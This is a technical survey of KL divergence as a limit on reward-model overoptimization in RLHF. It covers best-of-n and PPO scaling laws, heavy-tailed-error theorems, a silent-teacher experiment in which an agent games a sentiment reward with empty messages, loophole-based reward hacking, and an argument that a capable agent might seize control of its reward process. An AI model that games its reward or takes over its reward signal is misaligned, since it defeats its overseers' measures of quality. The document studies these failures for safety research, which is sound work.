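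Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Few quantities in this field allow such a prediction, and its success is the best experimental evidence that KL measures something real. The reinforcement learning formula was not tested as strictly, and it cannot be right very near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

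The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model. For reinforcement learning, the same α worked for all proxies, while β fell as the proxy grew. The same KL therefore did less damage with a larger reward model, so KL is a poor measure of harm without information about the proxy. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help.

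The gold model is itself a proxy, as one published sample illustrates. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score to 0.90 and lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge answer. An answer that exploits flaws in both models would count as a success. leogao acknowledges that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, which is plausibly most of the difficulty.

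Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, as the policy drifts to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. Since they judged their models "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", the smooth curves are evidence about drift in language models much weaker than today's. The curves provide no estimate of what happens when a policy finds an exploit and pursues it.

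### Comparing methods and penalties

Gao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning uses much more KL than best-of-n because each of its steps starts from where the last one ended, whereas best-of-n stays close to the reference policy. Without a penalty, KL in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

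In this comparison KL overstates the pressure from reinforcement learning, rather than understating it. Beirami and colleagues report that later work showed best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL. Much of the additional KL in reinforcement learning must then come from changes that barely raise the score. Correcting the best-of-n formula can only widen the KL gap between the two methods, since the true KL of best-of-n is at or below the published figure.

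Gao and colleagues mention "extremely small but well targeted perturbations", which would make KL divergence understate optimization pressure, but they report no run in which such a perturbation occurred.

The runs with a KL penalty are more relevant here. With a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B proxy, the gold score at a given KL was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping the run early would. However, the proxy score at a given KL was higher with the penalty. Two policies could therefore have the same KL and the same gold score V but different proxy scores U, so KL didn't measure all of the pressure on the proxy, even within one method.

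The same runs also support KL as a measure of optimization. KL predicted the gold score where the proxy score would have been misleading. It also predicted better than the number of training steps, because runs with a stronger penalty took many more steps to reach the same KL. Gao guessed that these extra steps "do something weird", such as additional exploitation of the proxy. The finding held in other environments but not under all training settings, and Gao was less confident in it than in the paper's other results.

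If a KL penalty works like early stopping, it helps only a developer who knows when to stop. This is consistent with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which says that the KL term alone has proved inadequate to prevent reward hacking. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy. Gao and colleagues observed less overoptimization with this limit than with an explicit KL penalty, and could not explain why.

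Fresh labels change what a given distance does as well. Suppose developers divide a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each one. If the constants stay the same and distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

V = d·(α − β·ln d + β·ln k).

The final policy is just as far from the original, but its gold score is higher by β·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it, and the result must fail once the rounds become very short.

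### Does a larger policy overoptimize sooner?

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against a 12M-parameter proxy and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. If more capable optimizers do more damage at the same KL, one might expect the larger policy to peak earlier. The larger policy started with a higher gold score, gained less from optimization, and had a lower KL after the same number of training steps. Results were similar with a 3B proxy.

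This is the best experimental evidence against the idea that capability drives overoptimization, but it compares only two policy sizes, and leogao calls it "very preliminary". Size is also an imperfect measure of search capability. In best-of-n, both policies sample without using the proxy score, and the same n gives the same KL, so the larger policy cannot search better. PPO, too, reinforces whatever the policy samples. Gao and colleagues suggest a further explanation, based on the view of Korbak and colleagues that KL-penalized training updates a prior. A larger policy may model the human demonstrations more accurately, which would give it a better starting point without adding pressure on the proxy.

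Later studies also found smaller gains for larger policies, but their other results conflict. In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), the average improvement from training against a fixed 32B reward model shrank from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9B to 200B parameters.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies of four sizes, from 0.6B to 8B. A 4B language model judged pairs of stories, and a 32B model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard. When the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the 8B policy peaked around step 130 and the 4B policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the roughly 460 steps. In a separate 4B run with such a judge, the policy's rating by its own judge kept rising after step 320 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. This looks like the pattern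 that Gao and colleagues expected but did not find.

With a judge that gave its verdict directly, however, larger policies did better and showed no such early decline. The early peak therefore depends on the judge as well as the policy. The results do not establish whether the larger policies peaked at a lower KL, because the saved KL values were smoothed and otherwise processed, and some are negative, which is impossible for true KL. Each curve also comes from a single run.

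Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compare KL across model sizes. They trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize posts, replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. At similar KL values, the 2.8B model overoptimized severely while the other two did not. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a workable KL budget depends on the model. The result is evidence against assuming that a KL value safe for one model is safe for another, but it does not support a simple link between capability and overoptimization, since only the middle-sized model failed. The researchers ran each configuration once, so chance may explain this pattern.

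The experiment also supports using a KL penalty to limit overoptimization. The 2.8B model trained stably with a KL penalty at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but with the entropy bonus it overoptimized even at rates ten and twenty times lower. An entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy back towards a reference policy, as a KL penalty does, and it can reward the policy for drifting further.

### How much optimization the data can support

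Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, treating the KL budget K as the measure of optimization pressure. Their argument applies to rewards the same inequality that can limit expected harm, E_π[F] ≤ KL + ln E_π0[exp(F)]. Suppose that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and let F be t times a response's reward above the average. The inequality then limits the expected gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and the best choice of t gives

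gain ≤ σ·√(2K).

This explains why the gold score at first rises in proportion to √KL. At 10 nats, the average gain cannot exceed about 4.5 standard deviations.

The data set a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the comparisons carry no information about any others. The best of m independent normal values lies on average no more than σ·√(2 ln m) above the mean. Combining the limits gives

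gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and proxies that come within a constant factor of this bound. Their advice is to let the KL budget grow in step with ln M. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. A 4B language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats of KL divergence). They repeated this with the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, computed over the same responses.

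For ten 0.6B proxies with noise-free labels, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The experiment rules out fast growth but barely distinguishes the predicted √(ln M) law from ln M at this model size. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests did favour √(ln M). Adding noise that reversed about a third of the labels made the fits slightly worse, and ln M then fit marginally better for the 0.6B proxy. Under either law, the gain grows slowly with more data. If it were strictly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

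This work strengthens the case for KL as a planning tool, because it ties the useful amount of KL to something developers can count. It is less informative about damage, because the bound levels off once K passes the limit set by the data, whereas real gold scores can fall. The same inequality limits losses to σ·√(2K), as it does gains, but only if very bad responses are as rare as a normal distribution implies. Aouad and colleagues found that gold scores were skewed towards bad responses for all four prompts they examined.

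Both methods also choose from responses that the reference policy has already written, so exploits that are hard to find had little chance to appear. An exploit with a probability of one in a million has less than a 1% chance of being among the 8,192 responses to a given prompt. Policy training could build up such behaviour from partial successes, but Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work.

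### Direction and size

Reward model experiments mostly vary how far a policy moves from its reference. A small example from Wahi isolates the effect of the direction it moves in. The reference policy gives three outputs with equal probability. All three have a true value of 0, but the proxy scores the second at 1 and the others at 0, so it overestimates quality by 0.33 on average. One policy raises the first output's probability to 70% and divides the rest equally. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.280 nats, and the average overestimate falls to 0.15. Another policy raises the second output's probability to 40% and lowers the third's by the same amount. Its KL divergence is only 0.013 nats, but the average overestimate rises to 0.40.

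Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in a model's weights. They trained a 3B language model on 24,379 mathematics problems, with a loophole in the context that let it earn reward without solving them. They split the change in each weight matrix into components and compared the direction of the largest one at steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction stayed the same. In a run without reward hacking, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run with hacking, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

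They next tried to prevent the turn. They took between one and ten "trusted" directions from a few supervised training steps on clean data, then discarded the part of each gradient outside those directions during reinforcement learning. For comparison, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning and two methods that act on the size or smoothness of updates: gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients, and sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights where small changes have little effect. The table gives the average true reward with the loophole removed.

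| Method | Highest value | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

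The difference after two passes is large, but all the methods reached a similar peak, so the trusted directions did not protect the model merely by preventing it from learning the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached a proxy reward near 0.9 within about 50 steps, while the run with one trusted direction had not reached it after 400.

It is less clear that direction explains the difference. The trusted directions came from clean training examples, which gave the method information about the true task that the other methods lacked. Discarding most of each gradient may also slow the discovery of any new behaviour, good or bad. A run restricted to the same number of random directions would help separate these explanations, but the paper is a preliminary workshop study of one model and does not include such a run.

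The experiment also does not compare direction with KL. Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization do not limit KL directly, and the size of a weight change is a poor guide to KL. All runs used the same weak KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, which did not stop ordinary reinforcement learning from collapsing. Deng and colleagues do not report each run's KL divergence from the reference policy, so it is unclear whether the policies that collapsed moved further from it than those that kept solving the problems.

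## Theorems on large proxy failures at small KL

Gao and colleagues warned of well-targeted changes that add little KL, and two theorems prove that such changes exist. The first, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* by Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, concerns proxies whose errors are occasionally enormous. Cohen and colleagues presented the second at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, and it concerns a reference policy trained to imitate trusted people.

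### Enormous scores at almost no KL

A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Wealth is heavy-tailed, for example, while human height is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within the limit.

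The proof constructs the policy. Choose a threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, lower the total for all other outputs to match, and keep the relative probabilities within each group. The outputs above the threshold score more than t each and make up c/t of the total, so they add about c or more to the average score. If p(t) is the reference policy's probability of scoring above t, the KL is at most

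(c/t)·ln( (c/t) / p(t) ) ≤ (c/t)·(−ln p(t)).

For a heavy-tailed score, −ln p(t) grows more slowly than any positive multiple of t. The KL therefore shrinks to zero as t grows, while the gain in average score stays at c or more. Since c can be any number, the gain can be arbitrarily large.

The table shows the KL for c = 10 and two reference distributions. The average score rises by about 15 in the heavy-tailed power-law case, where p(t) = 1/t³, and by about 10 in the light-tailed exponential case, where p(t) = exp(−t).

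| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL, power-law tail (nats) | KL, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the exponential tail, no policy can raise the average by 10 with a KL below about 7.6 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves more generally that, for a light-tailed quantity, a limit on KL also limits the average, and that the average approaches its starting value as the KL goes to zero.

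The construction also works for language models because each token simply extends the text and the score depends only on the finished text. A policy can therefore reproduce the new distribution token by token, with the same total KL. The proof does not cover agents in environments that respond unpredictably.

"Catastrophic" here means only that the true objective V ends up no higher than under the reference policy. If V has light tails in both directions, a policy with a tiny KL leaves V almost unchanged. KL then still limits the damage, even though it fails to measure how hard the policy has pushed the proxy. An online post about the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, points out that V could fall without limit despite a small KL if harm is also heavy-tailed.

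Developers usually aim for a fixed KL, not one close to zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* offers a toy model of this case, in which a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it hacks the score, and how severe each hack is. The policy can make its hacks more severe without adding KL by switching to a higher-scoring exploit that is equally rare under the reference policy. Switching to a much rarer exploit adds only a little KL. In the power-law example, a policy that hacks 1% of the time can raise its threshold from 1,000 to 1,000,000 by using another 0.21 nats. This raises the hacks' contribution to the average score from about 15 to about 15,000. To keep KL fixed, the policy must then use 0.21 fewer nats elsewhere. Hacking less often would reduce the 15,000 proportionally. If quality is normally distributed, 0.21 nats can raise it by at most 0.64 standard deviations,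 so a policy that maximizes the score lowers the quality of its ordinary responses first.

Heavy-tailed error also makes methods without a KL penalty fail. Suppose a developer keeps only outputs that score above some threshold, and the error is independent of V and has a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average V of the remaining outputs falls back to its value under the reference policy, because a very high score almost always comes from one extreme error. Selection this strict produces a large KL but no improvement in V.

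The theorem proves that these policies exist, but not that training will find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes them as one family of high-scoring policies among others and says that the outcome depends on training dynamics. In the last row of the table, the reference policy scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ outputs, so an optimizer that learns only from samples of that policy would in practice never encounter such a score. A commenter on the post similarly objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme scores to learn the behaviour, and that developers could easily spot such outliers. The commenter made an exception for a model that works out the scoring function and goes straight to the exploit. Kwa accepted the criticism as fair, but worried about future training methods that optimize better and are harder for people to inspect.

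### Light-tailed errors can also do damage

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also includes a positive theorem. If V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the average V under the best policy grows without limit as the penalty coefficient β falls towards zero. For tails as thin as those of a normal distribution, this follows from the exact solution, π0·exp(U/β)/Z. Since U = V + X, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and because V and X are independent, the policy favours high values of V exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. If V and X both have a standard normal distribution, β = 0.5 gives an average V of 2 at a KL of 4 nats, and β = 0.25 gives an average V of 4 at 16 nats. Half of the KL comes from raising X, but the average V never falls as β decreases.

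The theorem is good news about this kind of error more than about the penalty, because V keeps rising as the penalty weakens to nothing. It also depends heavily on independence, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. They give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of V and still ruins the result. V is standard normal. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a variance of 4, and otherwise there is no error. Nearly all of the highest scores then come from mediocre outputs with lucky errors. As the threshold for selection rises, the average V of the selected outputs settles at 1 instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but the errors favour outputs near the top of the mediocre range.)

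They also favor dependence as the explanation for the falling gold scores that Gao and colleagues measured. Heavy tails cannot be the cause if reward models have light-tailed errors, but responses with large errors may tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also prove that the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent, and shows that their relationship matters too. In one of its examples, the discrepancy tends to be large when the goal is close to zero. Optimizing the measure therefore drives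 the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail.

This can happen with real reward models. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems. Their data covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, best-of-n sampling improves at first and then deteriorates until it nearly always picks a wrong answer. The best correct and best incorrect scores draw level at roughly

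n = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ),

where μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average, with standard deviations of 1 for correct and 1.3 for incorrect answers, the crossover comes at about n = 260. This is a KL of only 4.6 nats, with no heavy tail anywhere. Yano and colleagues also show that heavy-tailed scores can be harmless if the correct answers have the heavier tail.

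### What the tails of real scores look like

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the Llama responses looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random strings were harder to classify, because one plot had an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail, but the Hill estimator, which measures tail heaviness from the largest observations, was consistent with a light tail.

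Because random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also ran a search that used the reward model's gradients to find token strings with high Starling scores. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. Its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, or −10 per token, which makes it nearly as improbable as a random string. Suppose a policy copies Llama 99% of the time and produces this string the other 1%. Its KL is about

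0.01·(ln 0.01 + 1,340) = 13.35 nats,

and its average score rises by only about 0.02. (The paper prints a minus sign in place of the plus, but its total is right.) With the same KL, a policy could restrict itself to the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's own responses.

KL therefore works well as a limit on exploits that look like gibberish. Fluent exploits would require much less KL, and this search selected only for high scores. It also covered a tiny part of the possible strings. The tests measured the score U, not the error X. A light-tailed U suggests that X is light-tailed too but doesn't prove it, because two heavy tails could in principle cancel.

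Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) took two partial answers by a small Llama model to a competition math problem and drew 5,000 reward samples for each. The upper tails closely matched a truncated normal distribution.

However, estimates of tail shape are fragile. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted a standard tail model to the toxicity scores of completions by four language models, with 30,000 prompts each. Scores clustered near their maximum of 1, which inflated the tail index to between 0.9 and 1.2. The index is positive for heavy tails and zero for exponential ones, so these values would suggest very heavy tails. After a transformation that removed the ceiling, the index for the top 1% of scores was between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise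 to a model's inputs raised the index by 0.28, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with the full sample. Zhou considers the results consistent with the light tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but notes that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a tail model of this kind or check its stability. The agreement is also indirect, because toxicity scores are not reward-model errors.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses "heavy" in a different sense. It estimates the reward tail separately for each prompt and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. But it first scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum. The theorem does not apply to these rewards because it requires unbounded scores.

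Today's reward models therefore show little sign of the theorem's heavy tails, but other sources of reward might have them. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* lists agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulator to produce values thousands of times larger than normal, judges whom a model persuades to give an enormous rating, and agents rewarded in money.

### Bounding the score

The simplest remedy is to limit the range of the score. If every score lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average can rise by at most √(KL/2). At 0.0003 nats, where the power-law example gained 15 points, the gain is at most about 0.012. Limiting the range therefore prevents the failure at vanishing KL. At 10 nats, however, the bound exceeds 1 and doesn't constrain the gain, so a rare exploit that earns the maximum score can still become common.

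Experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) support the remedy. The paper varied the KL penalty and the maximum reward in PPO training. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate, and lowering the maximum reward had a similar effect.

The limit has to apply to each output's score. If developers instead pass the average score through a bounded function and subtract a KL penalty, a heavy-tailed score lets the policy approach the function's maximum with almost no KL divergence. The penalty then pushes the policy even closer to the reference policy, and V stays at its initial value.

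Clipping the reward can also distort the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent with clipped rewards has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. When the true objective has extreme values, developers could leave the score unclipped and cap the probability ratio instead, as quantilizers do. Applying KL to occupancy measures instead of actions would not help, because the same argument applies to any distribution with a heavy-tailed score.

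### A reference policy that cannot rule out the exploit

The problem that Cohen and colleagues identify is a weakness in the reference policy, and bounding the score does not remove it. Their theorem already assumes a utility between 0 and 1.

The theorems concern an agent that takes actions and receives observations in one long sequence. Trusted people chose the early actions, and an idealized learner predicts what those people would do next. The learner combines every model of behaviour that a computer program can express. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more, and then reweights the programs by how well they have predicted the actions so far. This method is called Solomonoff induction. The reference policy is the weighted average of all the predictions.

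Let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem says that once E happens, some policy with nearly the highest possible utility has only a limited KL from the reference. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a modified version. It copies the original until E happens, and from then on it searches for a policy whose expected utility exceeds a target v, and follows it.
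2. The extra instructions add Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d bits. K is the length of the shortest description, ξ is the probability that the learner gave to the history so far, and d is a constant that covers the code for the search.
3. The modified program therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions, and the data have not changed the ratio of their weights.
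4. Every program in the mixture has a modified version, so when E happens, at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight predicts that the trusted people will now start maximizing U. The reference policy then gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximizing policy gives it. The KL is at most Δ bits, or 0.69·Δ nats.

This limit covers the rest of the agent's life, however long. If Δ were 30 bits, switching permanently would add at most 21 nats of KL divergence. Before E happens, the agent can copy the reference policy without using any of its KL budget. The formula doesn't include the trusted people's real behaviour. They might never maximize U after E, but the learner has no data from which to conclude this.

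The amount of training data does not appear in the limit either, although more data improves the learner's predictions. With more data, more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, let E be the arrival of a particular time step. After a million steps, "step 10⁹" is still in the future and takes only a few characters to write. After 10⁹ steps, "step 10^100" is just as easy to describe. The proposition allows any future time, however distant, so an agent that runs only briefly might not encounter the simplest such event. As a more ordinary example of novelty, Cohen and colleagues cite self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous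 datasets.

Cohen and colleagues use earlier work, not the theorem, to defend the premise that the high-utility policy is harmful. A capable agent that is clever enough to recognize the strategy could secure nearly maximal reward by taking control of the process that assigns it. In some settings, this may be the only way to secure that much reward.

The size of Δ is another difficulty. A budget of 10 nats is about 14 bits, and the code for a search over policies is far longer than that in any ordinary programming language. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the KL divergence the switch requires, so the actual divergence could be lower, but the theorem does not prove that the switch fits within a realistic budget. It does show that the required divergence doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life and hardly grows with the amount of training data, which undermines the hope that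 a KL budget becomes safer as the imitator improves.

### The silent teacher

No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, played the student and was also the reference policy for the teacher. A separate model rated the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

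They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore built a hard limit on total KL into the policy's architecture, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode.

The agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty messages use few tokens, so many of them fit into an episode. With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent used some of the allowed divergence to establish this pattern in the first few messages, and continuing it then added almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which added divergence only once and made room for more replies. The 10-nat limit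 was too small to allow the change of spacing, and the agent kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

The later silence adds little KL because KL compares the two policies after the same history, and Mixtral also predicts more empty messages when given a transcript full of them. This matches the central step of the proof, in which the agent incurs KL to move the reference policy into a simple pattern, which the reference policy then continues by itself.

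The architecture may explain part of the early spending. At the start of training, the policy's target was to spend one-sixteenth of its remaining budget on each token. An agent that kept to this target would spend about 87% of its budget in the first 32 tokens, whatever its objective. The architecture does not explain why the silence lasted after the budget was nearly gone.

Cohen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model better than the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agent better than the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. In this experiment, behaviour was worse with the larger KL budget, but it had already declined markedly with the smaller one.

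They then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent, whereas it should have fallen if the per-token average determined how strange a policy looks. The 20-nat agent in long episodes had the same average KL as the 10-nat agent in short ones, 0.039 nats per token, but sent empty messages far more consistently.

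The experiment also suggests that an agent can be closer in KL to an imitator than to the people it imitates. A policy that always behaves in a way the reference does once in 22,000 episodes has a KL of 10 nats from the reference. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations of this kind contains a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in answer to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the human writers. This is a judgement of plausibility, since nobody can compute the divergence from the human writers.

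The evidence is limited. The experiment had three runs with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. Silence is a mild failure, and it earns reward only because the sentiment model gives an empty reply half the maximum score. The experiment also did not test the claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple because they maximize reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe both the base model and the training as too weak to show the full failure.

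### Changing the reference and keeping KL

The theorem assumes an imitator that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues argue that it still matters because Solomonoff induction is an ideal of careful, open-minded prediction, and a flaw in the ideal should worry developers whose models come closer to it each year. Language models also train on the same kind of objective, since they minimize the KL divergence of the human data from the model. Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit and replacing the imitator.

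The replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Its pessimistic imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. Suppose there are two actions and two plausible models. One model gives the actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.5 each. The imitator then takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability, 0.2, it asks the person for help.

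If the set contains the correct model of the person, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. A policy's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. This closes the gap that the theorem relies on. If the person would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and so does every policy at a finite KL from the imitator. The designer can choose the probability that the correct model stays in the set permanently, but a higher probability requires a larger set, which makes the imitator more cautious.

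When the plausible models disagree completely, the cautious agent may assign zero probability to every action, and can then only ask for help. The requests become rarer, because the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite, but a probability that falls as t^(−0.4) satisfies this condition and still produces about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour may rule out some of what a superhuman system could achieve.

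Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute this imitator. An ensemble of language models might stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend one where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might omit the model that matters. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies a related idea to the agent's beliefs about reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible that a reward could be a very large negative number. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes averse to untried schemes because it has much to lose. It hands control to a trusted mentor when optimizing looks risky, and Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it will not be the first to cause any given simple event. Nobody has yet developed a version of this agent that a computer can run.

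## Multi-step environments and the planning horizon

In the silent-teacher experiment, the agent used much of its KL budget early and benefited for the rest of the conversation. The value of an early change like this depends on how long the task lasts and how much future reward the optimizer takes into account. In a simple model, we can vary both while keeping the KL of the change fixed.

### A door that stays open

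Suppose a task has T steps. At step 1 the agent can open a door, which the reference policy does with probability 0.01. Opening the door raises the proxy reward by 0.1 at every later step without adding anything of value. After step 1 the agent behaves exactly as the reference policy would.

A policy that always opens the door has a KL of ln(100), or about 4.6 nats, whatever T is. That averages 0.46 nats per step over 10 steps and 0.0046 over 1,000. The agent spends 90% of the 10-step task with the door open and 99.9% of the 1,000-step task, so the per-step average looks better as the exploit takes up more of the time.

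Always opening the door raises the average proxy score by 0.099·(T − 1) over the reference policy, which collects the bonus 1% of the time. With a penalty of 1 per nat of KL divergence, this gain exceeds the penalty from T = 48. The threshold rises surprisingly little if the reference policy opens the door less often. If it did so once in a billion tasks, always opening the door would incur a penalty of 20.7, and the gain would exceed it from T = 209.

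This calculation compares only two policies, and neither is optimal. The optimal policy under the penalized objective multiplies the odds of opening the door by exp(0.1·(T − 1)). It opens the door 2.7% of the time at T = 11, 53% at T = 48 and 99.5% at T = 100, so behaviour changes gradually with T rather than all at once at 48 steps.

An optimizer that counts only the current step's reward gains nothing by opening the door, because the bonus starts at step 2. It leaves the probability of opening the door at 1%, even in a task of 1,000 steps. In the same task, an optimizer that counts 10 steps opens the door 2.4% of the time, and one that counts 100 steps opens it 99.5% of the time. All three have the same proxy, reference policy and KL penalty per nat. Many algorithms shorten the horizon with a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. Here, a factor of 0.9 per step has the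 same effect as counting 10 steps, and a factor of 0.99 has the same effect as counting 100.

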